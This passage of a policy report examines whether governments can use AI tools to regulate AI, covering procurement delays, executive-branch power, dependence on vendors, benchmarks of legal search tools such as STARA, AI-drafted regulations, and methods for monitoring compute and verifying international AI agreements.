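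The capacity to regulate and the will to do it affect each other. Opponents of regulation often say that governments botch whatever they regulate, and legislators have little reason to pass a testing rule that nobody can check. Some monitoring also doesn't need the consent of those being monitored. McGuire notes that before 1987 the parties to arms treaties relied almost entirely on their own intelligence to verify them, and AI could help analysts do that work. Lewis's example from Sudan is a reason to be careful with the results.

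The lack of political will is therefore a much stronger objection to creating a pre-agent period by international agreement than to tools that one agency can use alone.

### Slow institutions

Even a government that wants AI tools may take years to put them to use. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, call government adoption of software "famously slow and clumsy" and expect it to lag behind private adoption for some time. In their view, the US government has been interested and has tried, which makes the problem harder to fix.

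A safety institute that wants software for reading developers' safety reports has to describe what it needs, invite bids, handle complaints from losing bidders, get security approval and train its staff. These steps make up much of L_p, the delay between when a tool is usable and when it is used, and a better model doesn't shorten any of them.

Some supporters hope to get around this by building tools outside government and keeping them ready for an emergency. But the government would still have to adopt them during the emergency. Suppose a charity has built a good report reader, and then a company's new model causes a serious accident. The institute would have to decide whether the charity's software is secure and whether it may process the company's confidential documents, and then teach its staff what the warnings mean. That could take as long as building its own tool. Critics also complain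 that people who call for streamlining procurement rarely say who could do it. An outside researcher can't change federal contracting rules, and an official who can may have good reasons not to, such as the risk of a lawsuit.

The best answer is that slow adoption is a reason to begin early. Agencies that adopt tools gradually can test them, hire people who understand them and drop the ones that don't work. If they wait, a cyberattack or a visible failure may force them to rush and cut corners, and there may be fewer suppliers to choose from by then. Agencies could also avoid some delays by accepting each other's security approvals and using standard contract terms.

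This reply is plausible, but its supporters have mostly argued for it without measuring whether gradual adoption is safer. The years before office agents spread have passed, so this reply can help only with future tools and agents, and only if agencies can shorten their delays without dropping the checks that make early adoption safer.

### Who gains most

Building governance capacity in one public body often creates problems for another. O'Keefe and colleagues start from the hypothesis that, without countermeasures, AI will strengthen the executive branch at the expense of Congress and the courts. Control of data centres and models is easier to centralise than control of millions of people, and a president can direct the use of AI more decisively than several hundred legislators who disagree. The executive also has more tasks to give to AI than the other branches do.

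In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), a lecture on presidential power, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes five ways this could happen. AI-driven attacks could justify permanent emergency powers. Automated surveillance could allow the government to enforce every law against everyone. Personalised propaganda could drown out critics, and secrecy could hide military AI systems that even their designers can't explain. Finally, a president could use AI to control the civil service.

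Better enforcement tools can change what a law does. Legislators set harsh penalties expecting prosecutors to concentrate on serious cases, because there have never been enough prosecutors to pursue every case. Rozenshtein imagines a system that finds every person who has overstayed a visa and drafts an action against each one. The law would then be much harsher in practice than legislators intended, even though nobody had changed it.

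The kind of control over officials that Rozenshtein describes has already begun. In 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that told them to return to the office, accept downsizing and pledge loyalty, or resign. Rozenshtein thinks a government could train a model on a president's speeches and orders and use it to check whether every memo agrees with the president's preferences. Officials' slowness and expert dissent now limit what a president can do, so Rozenshtein asks whether some of the friction that reformers want to remove protects people from tyranny.

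Using only non-agentic AI would help with some of this. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about AI agents that obey every order, never leak and never refuse, and a government that keeps decisions with people keeps officials who can disobey, leak or refuse. But a tool can produce the visa list, the sorted emails and the memo checker when asked. An official still makes the final decision in each case, but it may be a worse decision for the public.

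Companies are well placed to gain too. Of the hundred organisations that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, ranked highest for AI lobbying in 2025, 91 were corporations or their trade associations. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). These figures don't measure how much the lobbyists use AI, but AI could make that money go further. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier warned, as The Washington Times (2023) reported, that lobbyists could use AI to write small changes to large bills that benefit a client and that legislators would struggle to notice. Work that took a highly paid team days or weeks would become almost instant. A lobbyist succeeds if the legislator's aide misses even one such change. Legislators who don't understand AI also can't tell when a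 lobbyist misrepresents it, as the Washington Examiner's *Every bill will be an AI bill. Why isn't America fluent?* points out, and those who benefit from that ignorance are already adopting the tools.

In reply, O'Keefe and colleagues propose speeding up AI for the courts and Congress in particular, so that these branches can keep up with the executive. Their proposal resembles Forethought's differential AI development. They ask in their research agenda whether AI could help Congress negotiate and draft a law soon after an abuse comes to light, and whether a system could audit the executive's AI without revealing secrets. Rozenshtein proposes that Congress restore its Office of Technology Assessment, but adds that expertise doesn't guarantee the will to use it. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, expects AI to help legislatures with research and oversight. Davidson, Finnveden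 and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, want AI developers to share their most advanced systems with several parties, so that no small group has exclusive access.

Understaffed legislatures may gain the most from AI at first, but equal access wouldn't even out the power between them and companies. In Vermont, legislators have no offices or paid staff, and Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* describes how AI transcripts of hearings let state lawmakers follow hundreds of bills across committees. Lobbyists use the same transcripts. If AI doubled everyone's output, the 63 people who lobbied on AI for Microsoft in 2025 would do the work of 126, and a legislator working alone would do the work of two. Legislatures would need more help than the companies get, and that help would need funding.

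Forethought has also become more worried about this. Its *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to check how governments use AI, and that nobody may be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. The same AI tools do more good if the inspector general and the legislature have them before the president's office does, but the executive's larger budgets make the opposite order more likely.

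### Dependence on the firms being regulated

Under the plan, officials would use AI to regulate AI companies, and would probably buy it from those companies. A safety institute might use a developer's model to look for gaps in that developer's safety report.

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic showed how hard it can be to leave a supplier. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain" risk after the company refused to let it use Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, point out that the ban on Anthropic's products in federal agencies came with a six-month phase-out, and that the administration later softened it. They see this partly as a sign that institutional pressure mattered more than a real security threat. They also argue that the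 government would have been poorly placed to act if the threat had been real. Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all include Claude in products that federal agencies use, so an agency that bought from all three to stay independent could end up relying on the same model each time.

Dependence could also change who makes policy. When a US agency writes a regulation, it normally has to publish a draft and take public comments. When it buys an AI system, a few officials and a company agree on what the system may do, and Goodwin and Salem argue that those choices increasingly determine policy. Tech Policy Press' *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose* similarly argues that, in public technology projects, reliance on a few suppliers has let them drive an agenda that the state should set.

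Officials who rely on a product may also hesitate to restrict it. If an office program turned out to be dangerous, a government that ran on it would find it harder to ban than one that didn't. Critics of wider AI adoption expect the same with AI models, and they doubt that better-informed regulators would make up for it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) argues that large AI companies and governments already work together to weaken regulation, most often by claiming that it stifles innovation, and calls on policymakers to treat this as an emergency. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* compares governments' investment in AI with their past support for oil, coal and tobacco. Neither work isolates the effect of officials using AI tools, so they are better evidence that capture exists than that adoption causes it.

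The loss of skill is a slower problem. A junior official learns to judge safety reports by reading many of them and having a senior colleague correct mistakes. If a model reads every report first, the junior may learn mainly to read its summaries, and after a few years nobody in the office may be able to tell when a summary is wrong. Goodwin and Salem expect AI to displace career officials, who can warn Congress about abuses as well as provide expertise. They also cite research finding that people tend to trust AI recommendations over human judgment, even when they know the AI may be wrong. This research supports the concern about checking but doesn't measure whether officials lose skills over time.

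Dependence on a single vendor has practical remedies. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and Goodwin and Salem want the civil service to build its own tools, especially for national security. A government could also run openly available models on its own computers, though this could make presidential power harder to check. Rozenshtein notes that Meta couldn't stop the government from using Llama on employees' emails because the model was freely available, whereas Anthropic could at least refuse. Goodwin and Salem think the law, rather than companies, should set limits on government use of AI, and they propose that Congress bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

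Supporters can also point out that a government without its own AI tools still relies on developers' tests and outside consultants, much as bank regulators under Basel II relied on risk models that they couldn't check. In-house staff who use several models, and sometimes work without any, would probably be better at noticing when a company was misleading them. Non-agentic AI also helps because officials can put the same question to another model, while an agency that has handed an entire process to an agent may forget how to run it.

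### What each side expects to find

Some of this dispute is about values, such as how much friction a government ought to have, and evidence won't settle that part. But much of the rest is about facts, and there the two sides should expect to observe different things.

| Question | If supporters are right | If critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI tools analyse and draft regulation reliably? | Officials save time even after checking the work, and they catch the serious errors | Fluent drafts contain errors that only scarce experts notice, so checking uses up the time saved |
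| Can AI help monitor compute and verify agreements? | Tools detect hidden chips or forbidden training with limited access, and states agree to more once the tools work | Tools pass trials, but states refuse access and sign only agreements without checks |
| Can AI forecasts help officials prepare? | Forecasts are accurate on policy questions, and officials change plans because of them | Forecasts are weak on rare events, or officials ignore the ones they dislike |
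| Can AI improve public consultation? | More people take part, summaries keep minority views, and governments act on the results | Organised groups flood consultations with AI-written comments, or governments shelve the results |
| Have governments adopted the tools? | The adoption gap narrows, and regulators and legislatures are among the adopters | Companies and the executive pull further ahead, and a few vendors supply nearly everyone |
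| Can capacity keep pace with agents? | Agencies shorten their delays enough to have protections working before dangerous agents spread | Agents improve several times over while an agency completes one purchase |

Mixed results are likely. If the tools work but nobody uses them, better models won't help, and supporters should turn to procurement and politics. If officials use tools that don't work, the government may be worse off, because it will have more confidence in bad answers. The case against the plan would be weaker if a regulator used a tool to catch a violation that its staff had missed and then acted on it, especially against a company that had supplied the regulator's software.

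## Whether AI tools can analyse and draft regulation reliably

An official who uses AI for legal work saves time only if checking the output takes less time than doing the work unaided. The difficulty of checking depends on the task. Making a regulation involves finding the provisions that already apply, comparing them across jurisdictions, noticing which ones conflict or have become pointless, weighing proposals for change, and drafting the new text. AI tools have done well at finding provisions, but there is little evidence on how well they draft.

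By mid-2025, a city government was already using a good legal search tool that ran on an openly available model, so governments don't need to hold back agents to have one. Most of the tests used models from 2024 to early 2026, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

### Finding the provisions that apply

Suppose a safety institute is preparing a rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents, and wants to find every existing federal duty to report accidents. The usual way to connect a language model to a set of documents is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software splits the documents into passages, selects the few that best match the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them.

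This works poorly for legal codes. The institute wants hundreds of provisions, and the model receives only a handful. Many provisions are also sentence fragments. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a paragraph in the US Code about "any efficiencies or cost savings" from moving agencies into a corporation. Only an earlier sentence explains that the President must send Congress a plan covering those savings, and only a definition elsewhere identifies the corporation.

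Surani and colleagues, working with Stanford's RegLab, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) to deal with both problems. For the safety institute, it would work like this:

1. Software splits the code along its own divisions into passages of about 1,000 words and records where each one belongs.
2. It attaches the context that each passage needs, such as headings, definitions, the opening words of a list and any later text that changes the meaning.
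3. The official describes what counts as relevant, ideally with examples. A language model expands the description into detailed criteria, for instance that the duty must fall on a company and that an accident must trigger it.
4. A keyword filter reduces the code to a few thousand candidates. The official can switch the filter off and pay for a full search.
5. The model compares each candidate with the criteria separately, gives a reason for accepting or rejecting it, and extracts details such as the deadline for reporting.
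6. The official reviews the resulting list, which has a citation for every entry.

Surani and colleagues tested STARA against lists that people had compiled by hand. In a search for federal crimes, STARA found 99.8 percent of the provisions on the best earlier list and 514 that weren't on it, and 98 percent of its results were correct. In a search for reports that federal agencies owe Congress, it returned 6,814 sections of the U.S. Code, 96 percent of them correct.

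The researchers estimated precision by checking 50 random results from each search, so 96 percent means that 48 were right. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 86 percent, in which case the list of reports would contain more than 900 wrong entries instead of about 270. The recall figures also do not account for provisions that both STARA and the human compilers missed. In an early version of the paper, the researchers reported 2,305 federal crimes, but they later cut the total to 1,983 because they had counted some sections more than once.

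Most of STARA's advantage came from the added context. With only the raw text and basic instructions, the same model had a precision of 58 percent on crimes. Context helped even more when the model had to extract the prohibited conduct, the severity of the offence and the penalty. It got all of these right for 28 percent of provisions without the added context and 76 percent with it. About a quarter of the descriptions were still wrong or incomplete, so an official who relied on them without checking the statute would regularly make mistakes.

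General research tools did far worse on the same search. Google's Deep Research found 14 percent of the known crimes and OpenAI's found 4 percent. Westlaw's AI tool for legal surveys found 7 percent. It also returned 121 provisions that don't exist, more than half of its output, according to Stanford RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

San Francisco used STARA to list its commissions, which the city had failed to count reliably for years. The tool found all 111 known commissions in the texts it searched, along with 33 more. The search took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents in computing. Two city employees doing a similar search by hand found 60 and 86 percent of the known commissions in about two hours, and the researchers estimated that a full manual search would cost around $3,000. Their comparison leaves out the time needed to check STARA's list, but the saving would still be large after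 a full day of checking.

Such a search can also help find noncompliance. Researchers used STARA to identify 1,119 reports that agencies must submit for publication, but found only 42 on the official website. They looked for 55 of the missing reports elsewhere online and found 12. A regulator could use the same method to list every report that a set of AI laws requires and check which are missing.

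### Comparing laws across jurisdictions

Comparing laws across jurisdictions is harder because the tool must answer correctly for every jurisdiction, including those with no relevant provision. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months a year compiling a comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) used their work to build LaborBench, a test that asks whether a given state has a given rule. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA and two commercial products on 1,647 of these yes-or-no questions.

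| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Best standard RAG system | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The last row exists because the attorneys' compilation had gaps. The researchers examined all 181 cases in which STARA answered "yes" and the official answer was "no". In 135 of them, STARA had found a real provision that the attorneys had missed. Many of these provisions concerned when a state may let people keep overpaid benefits, so the omissions could mislead anyone relying on the official tables.

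Some of the people who ran this test had also built STARA, and they corrected the answer key only for STARA's results. Its corrected score of 92 percent is therefore not comparable with the commercial products' scores. Applying the same correction to every product would probably not change the ranking. In a sample of 47 apparent false alarms from Westlaw, five were correct. If that rate held for all 596 of Westlaw's apparent false alarms, its accuracy would rise by less than four percentage points.

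STARA's remaining mistakes are ones a hurried lawyer might make. It misread a Michigan law that lets the state share food stamp information as permission to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments. It counted expired rules that were still printed in the code, partly because the questions didn't specify how to treat them. It also missed part-time work rules that some states had put in regulations, because the test covered only statutes.

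On 24 questions about who is excluded from unemployment insurance, 12 of Lexis+'s answers changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty. An agency that bought Lexis+ would need to test the way its staff use it, as well as the tool itself.

For AI governance, the equivalent task would be to identify which states require developers to report incidents, protect whistleblowers or commission audits. STARA already covers all fifty state codes, so a regulator could try this now. The unemployment results may not carry over, because AI laws are newer and their definitions vary more.

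### Conflicts and outdated duties

A search tool can list every duty of a certain type, and a person can then pick out the obsolete ones. For example, the US Federal Reserve still sends Congress an annual report on obstacles to the circulation of $1 coins, although the US stopped minting those coins for circulation in 2012. The Fed has recommended ending the requirement ever since.

San Francisco tried this on a larger scale. The City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) reported that STARA had found 528 reports that city law requires, 488 of which the city could change by ordinary legislation. City departments reviewed the list and decided which reports were still useful. The City Attorney then proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34. One of the reports proposed for deletion concerned newspaper racks that the city had already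 removed.

The resulting ordinance was 362 pages long when it reached a vote in July 2026. The Board of Supervisors passed it by 7 votes to 4 after complaints that nobody could follow so many changes at once (Mission Local, 2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar, who voted against it, had used Anthropic's Claude to understand what it changed. Another opponent objected that audits of the city's surveillance technology would happen every five years instead of annually. Before the vote, supervisors restored several reporting duties, including one that requires the police and the district attorney to share data on domestic violence. The board's clerk said she couldn't review and accurately summarise the proposal in the two days she had, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

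The objections in these reports were to the choice of cuts and the size of the package, not to mistakes in STARA's list. But AI had made it much easier to propose changes, and the clerk and the supervisors still had to read them.

Detecting conflicts automatically is a different problem from listing duties, because real conflicts are rare. Suppose a code has 10,000 provisions, of which 1 percent truly conflict with something else, and a tool is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds. It flags 95 of the 100 real conflicts. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 harmless provisions, which is 495. The chance that a flag is right is therefore:

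P(conflict | flag) = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

If a lawyer takes half an hour to check each flag, the 590 flags take 295 hours, or about eight working weeks, and more than six of those weeks go on false alarms. That is still far less than the 5,000 hours needed to read all 10,000 provisions at the same speed. But the tool also missed five conflicts, which are among the 9,410 provisions that nobody will read. A lawyer who finds that five out of six flags are wrong may also start dismissing them too quickly and miss real conflicts that the tool found.

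The same tool would look much better in a test where half the provisions conflicted, because 95 percent of its flags would be right. LaborBench is roughly balanced, so we can't use its precision figures to predict how a tool would perform when problems are rare. Reducing false alarms would help most. If the tool were right about 99 percent of harmless provisions, it would raise 99 false alarms, and about half its flags would be correct.

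Real conflicts involve at least two provisions, and 10,000 provisions form nearly 50 million pairs. A tool that compared every pair and raised one false alarm per 10,000 pairs would produce about 5,000 false alarms. To reduce that number, it would have to compare only provisions on the same subject, and would then tend to miss contradictions between distant parts of the code, which people also find hardest to spot. STARA's published tests cover searches for one kind of provision and don't measure how well it finds contradictions.

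The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used AI to find federal regulations that go further than the law requires. It planned to run a tool over about 200,000 regulations and eliminate roughly half of them, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the tool had helped make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks.

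FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* uses documents released under freedom of information law to describe SweetREX, a tool that recommended whether to keep, delete or partly delete each rule. Attorneys were to review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. But reviewers were instructed to treat elimination as "the default case" and to write down a reason if they disagreed.

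Deleting flagged provisions by default makes false alarms much more dangerous. In an ordinary search, a reviewer who ignores a false flag leaves a harmless provision in place. With default deletion, ignoring the same flag removes the provision, so in the example above staff would have to object 495 times to keep the rules that the tool had wrongly marked. Staff reviewing a hundred sections a day would formally make every decision, but in practice the tool's flags would determine most of them.

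According to The Daily Beast, one HUD employee told reporters that the tool had made several errors, including on whether language fell outside the statute. Individual complaints like this don't give an error rate. DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut the time needed for rulemaking by at least 90 percent, but a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that its estimate of how long people take to review public comments was "wildly incorrect". FedScoop's source couldn't tell from the documents whether HUD had rescinded any rule because of the tool.

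### Scoring policy proposals

Legislators and regulators also have to compare proposals that haven't become law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores AI policies on five attributes: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each attribute has a weighted list of criteria, 31 in all. Under safety and security, for instance, testing requirements carry 25 percent of the weight and whistleblower protection 10 percent.

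The tool splits a bill into overlapping passages of 200 words. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, processes each passage and the definition of each criterion. If *a* is the list for a passage and *b* the list for a criterion, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

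The tool keeps the highest score any passage gets on each criterion. The weighted scores show a legislator which goals the bill addresses, and the tool displays the relevant excerpts.

Carvão and colleagues developed the criteria with a set of 91 policies, mostly American, and then ran the tool on 883 documents from AGORA, Georgetown University's database of AI governance documents. They interviewed 24 experts, who commented on the criteria and suggested changes. The experts found the numerical weights too abstract to criticise, so the researchers adjusted the weights partly through text analysis and partly by their own judgment.

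The tool scored 73 of the 91 policies highest on the attribute under which the researchers had filed them, which is the closest thing to a measure of its accuracy. Since the same policies had helped to shape the criteria, this is stronger evidence that the tool agrees with its designers than that the designers are right. The paper's main text doesn't report how often the tool agrees with experts who score the same bills independently. For the larger set, the researchers spot-checked the tool's classifications against AGORA's own labels.

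The weakest results are for safety, the attribute that matters most for governing dangerous AI. The 20 policies filed under safety and security scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety (53.3). Carvão and colleagues think the policies really do overlap, since both subjects include cybersecurity. They may be right, but the gap is too small for an official to use in deciding which bills belong to a safety regulator.

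Carvão and colleagues also compared their tool with six commercial language models. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 both scored antitrust at 100, and scored industrial policy at 2.5 and 0 respectively. Their tool scored antitrust at 50 and industrial policy at 39. The researchers think the commercial models oversimplified a complicated law. But the models may have been right to treat it as mainly an antitrust law, and the tool's embedding scores may bunch together in the middle, which the researchers acknowledge can happen. Independent scores from experts would help to decide between these explanations.

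The tool's biggest limitation is that it measures whether a bill discusses a subject, without distinguishing provisions that require something from provisions that exempt companies from it. A bill that freed developers from safety testing could score well on testing. Several experts also warned that a law's effect depends on funding and enforcement, and one suggested adding enforcement to every list of criteria. The scores are useful for sorting bills before someone reads them, but they are not judgments of quality, and Carvão and colleagues don't claim that they are.

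### Drafting rules

ProPublica (2026) reported in January that the US Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini model draft new safety regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that it "shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days. He also said the department needed rules that were "good enough", not perfect.

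At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. He entered a topic the audience suggested, and the model produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces and explains a planned rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. An agency can't make a rule without that text, so it was probably the hardest part to write.

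Department staff were meant to catch errors. Some doubted that proofreading would be enough, because writing these rules requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and the case law, and a mistake could injure someone. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, according to ProPublica. A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, which it hadn't published when ProPublica reported the story. These accounts describe a plan and one demonstration, so they can't show how often the drafts are wrong.

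Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it made sense to try the tools, with a lot of scepticism. US law requires agencies to base their rules on reasoned decisions. When an official decides what a rule should do and asks a model to tidy the wording, the official has still done the reasoning. But if the model supplies both the rule and the explanation, the agency may have trouble showing a court that anyone did.

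Invented citations are the best-known kind of legal error by AI. Afane and colleagues noted in early 2026 that more than 400 court cases worldwide had involved citations or statutes made up by AI tools, mostly consumer chatbots. This count can't be turned into an error rate, because it includes only the fabrications that somebody noticed and nobody knows how many legal documents people wrote with AI.

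Fabrications are also among the easiest errors to prevent, because an agency can automatically check whether every cited provision exists. A lawyer has to check whether a real provision supports the sentence that cites it, but this usually takes only a few minutes. Omissions are much harder to catch because there is nothing in the draft to look up. If a draft rule on incident reporting overlooks an existing duty to report the same incident to another agency, the reviewing official would need to know about that duty already or search for it separately. An agency could use a careful search tool like STARA to look for such duties before using a general model to draft anything.

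### How to measure reliability in real use

The best test would be for an agency to assign its upcoming rules at random to two teams of expert staff, one using AI tools and one working as usual. Reviewers who didn't know which team had written each draft would check for legal errors, missing provisions and weak reasoning. Upcoming rules make a better test than published ones because a language model may have seen published rules during training and could reproduce the right answer without working it out.

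The agency would also need to record all the hours that staff spent, including checking and rewriting, and put a price on mistakes. The total cost of each approach would be:

cost = hours × hourly cost + (number of errors of each kind × cost of that kind of error)

In the 10,000-provision example, using the tool saves 4,705 hours compared with reading everything, which is worth about $940,000 at $200 an hour. If lawyers reading everything would miss nothing, the tool is worth using as long as its five missed conflicts cost less than about $190,000 each. An overlooked contradiction about newspaper racks costs far less than that, but one about aircraft maintenance could lead to many deaths.

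Human reviewers also miss things. The Labor Department's attorneys overlooked 135 provisions, and the two San Francisco employees missed 14 and 40 percent of the known commissions. If staff reading the code by hand missed more than five of the 100 conflicts, the tool would be cheaper and more accurate. A trial therefore has to measure human errors as carefully as the AI's. It also has to follow the finished rules for a few years, because some mistakes appear only when a company sues or an inspector tries to enforce the rule.

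## Whether AI can help monitor compute and verify international agreements

Arms inspectors have a harder job than an agency testing a legal search tool against public statutes, because the evidence belongs to the state they are checking, and that state may be hiding some of it. An agency can use a search tool by itself, but several governments can create a pre-agent period together only if each can check that the others are holding back on autonomous agents.

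AI can help inspectors sort evidence, and some verification methods already work in data centres whose owners cooperate. The main obstacles to catching owners who try to cheat are that some of the hardware needed is still being designed and that states would rather keep some sites closed.

### Why governments watch chips

Code and data are easy to copy and hide, but a large training run needs a building full of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for governments to focus on compute: outsiders can detect it, governments can stop people from buying it, and its quantity gives a rough idea of how capable a model is.

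Some laws already set thresholds based on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps in computing) to train it. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until a new order revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Fixed thresholds also go out of date, because the compute used in the largest training runs doubles about every six months.

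The compute in a training run is:

C = N × P × u × t

A training run's total compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the run's length in seconds. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and the run achieves 40 percent of that for 90 days, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its server and cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. That much power use is hard to hide, although a developer who accepts a slower run can use fewer chips.

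### What inspectors can observe

| Evidence | What it shows | How AI could help | What inspectors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who bought chips, and how many | Match buyers' names across company and shipping registers | Resold and smuggled chips |
| Satellite and infrared images | New buildings and waste heat | Pick out likely sites from many images | Small sites, or chips inside ordinary factories |
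| Power use | How hard a site is working | Flag consumption that doesn't fit the declared work | Whether the work is AI or, for example, climate modelling |
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours, chip types and network use | Sort training from other jobs | Chips that developers own, and jobs split between providers |
| Traffic between chips | Whether many chips are working on one job | Compare the traffic with the declared job | Jobs that disguise their traffic |
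| Records kept by chips | How many operations the chips performed | Find gaps and contradictions | Records that the owner has altered |

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". Cloud billing records are deployable now because providers already collect them to charge customers and detect fraud. Machine-learning classifiers can use the same kind of data, and on one public dataset they recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers have not systematically tested them on customers who disguise their jobs, and accuracy falls when a customer splits training between providers. Forbidden training runs would also be rare, so most alarms would probably be false.

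Cloud providers could soon check the identities of large customers, as banks do. Each provider could do this easily enough, but a customer refused by one can go to another, so providers would have to share information.

Power monitoring is ready only for coarse detection. BLOOM, an open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. The 45-megawatt site above would draw 300 times as much, so it should be much easier to spot. It is harder to tell what a site is doing. According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power data would lead inspectors to mistake other heavy computing for AI training.

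### Six ways to check an agreement

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in two. Inspectors have to check that the uses of compute a state declares are what it says they are, and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. They propose six layers of verification:

1. Security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips do or prevent them from running unapproved software.
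2. Network taps, which are devices that intercept data passing between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work.
3. Sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. Inspectors repeat part of the declared work on trusted chips and check that all the declared work adds up to what the sensors imply.
4. Whistleblower programmes that let staff report violations confidentially.
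5. Interviews with staff, which might reveal inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence, including informants, intercepted communications and hacking.

Some researchers propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people. They think a complete version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, and that several would cover each other's weaknesses. If each layer independently missed half of all violations, all six together would miss one in 64, and the three that rely on people would miss one in eight.

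Those figures are too optimistic if the layers fail together. A small, loyal team that keeps its secret from colleagues can defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. Baker and colleagues accept that how well both work depends on the accomplices. They call the six layers "largely independent", which is more believable for a power sensor and an informant than for two methods that rely on the same staff.

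The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so states could start with those. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. For example, researchers still need tests for code and data that a state has designed to fool inspectors when they re-run it, and engineers need to build tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they found a plausible approach to every problem they identified, but these approaches are still far from being devices that have survived attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

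AI could help with most layers of verification, for instance by analysing tap data, estimating how much power a declared job should use, or translating intercepted messages, but it can't replace the tap.

### Chips that keep their own records

A meter inside each chip would give inspectors the most direct evidence. Ansari compares three designs.

One design puts thousands of small security blocks on an AI chip. Each block holds an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on Nvidia's widely used H100. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, but they are all exposed on the chip's surface.

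Another design seals a separate processor in a case with the AI chip to monitor the instructions and data going in and out. One case is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but the whole system fails if an attacker opens it. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

The cheapest option is to use the H100's existing performance counters. Engineers built them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. The counters could help a domestic regulator whose data centres cooperate. Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

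Meters for governance have no working prototypes, so Ansari rates them as needing R&D. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop them, and that it would take another four years before enough chips have them. Counting from April 2026, when his taxonomy came out, enough chips would have meters sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Governments that want to hold agents back before then would have to rely on inspections, existing records and intelligence.

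The delay could also make meters harder to require, because a government can do this most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks that period may last about as long as development would take. The mechanisms that treaties need most are also the least mature.

AI could shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the new chips, and data centres would have to install them in place of the old ones.

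Ansari suggests holding the chips to the standard that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to nuclear material, where seals and cameras make tampering visible. He doesn't think the chips need to be impossible to break into. A broken seal gives inspectors a reason to ask questions, even if they don't know what happened behind it.

### Agreements on running models

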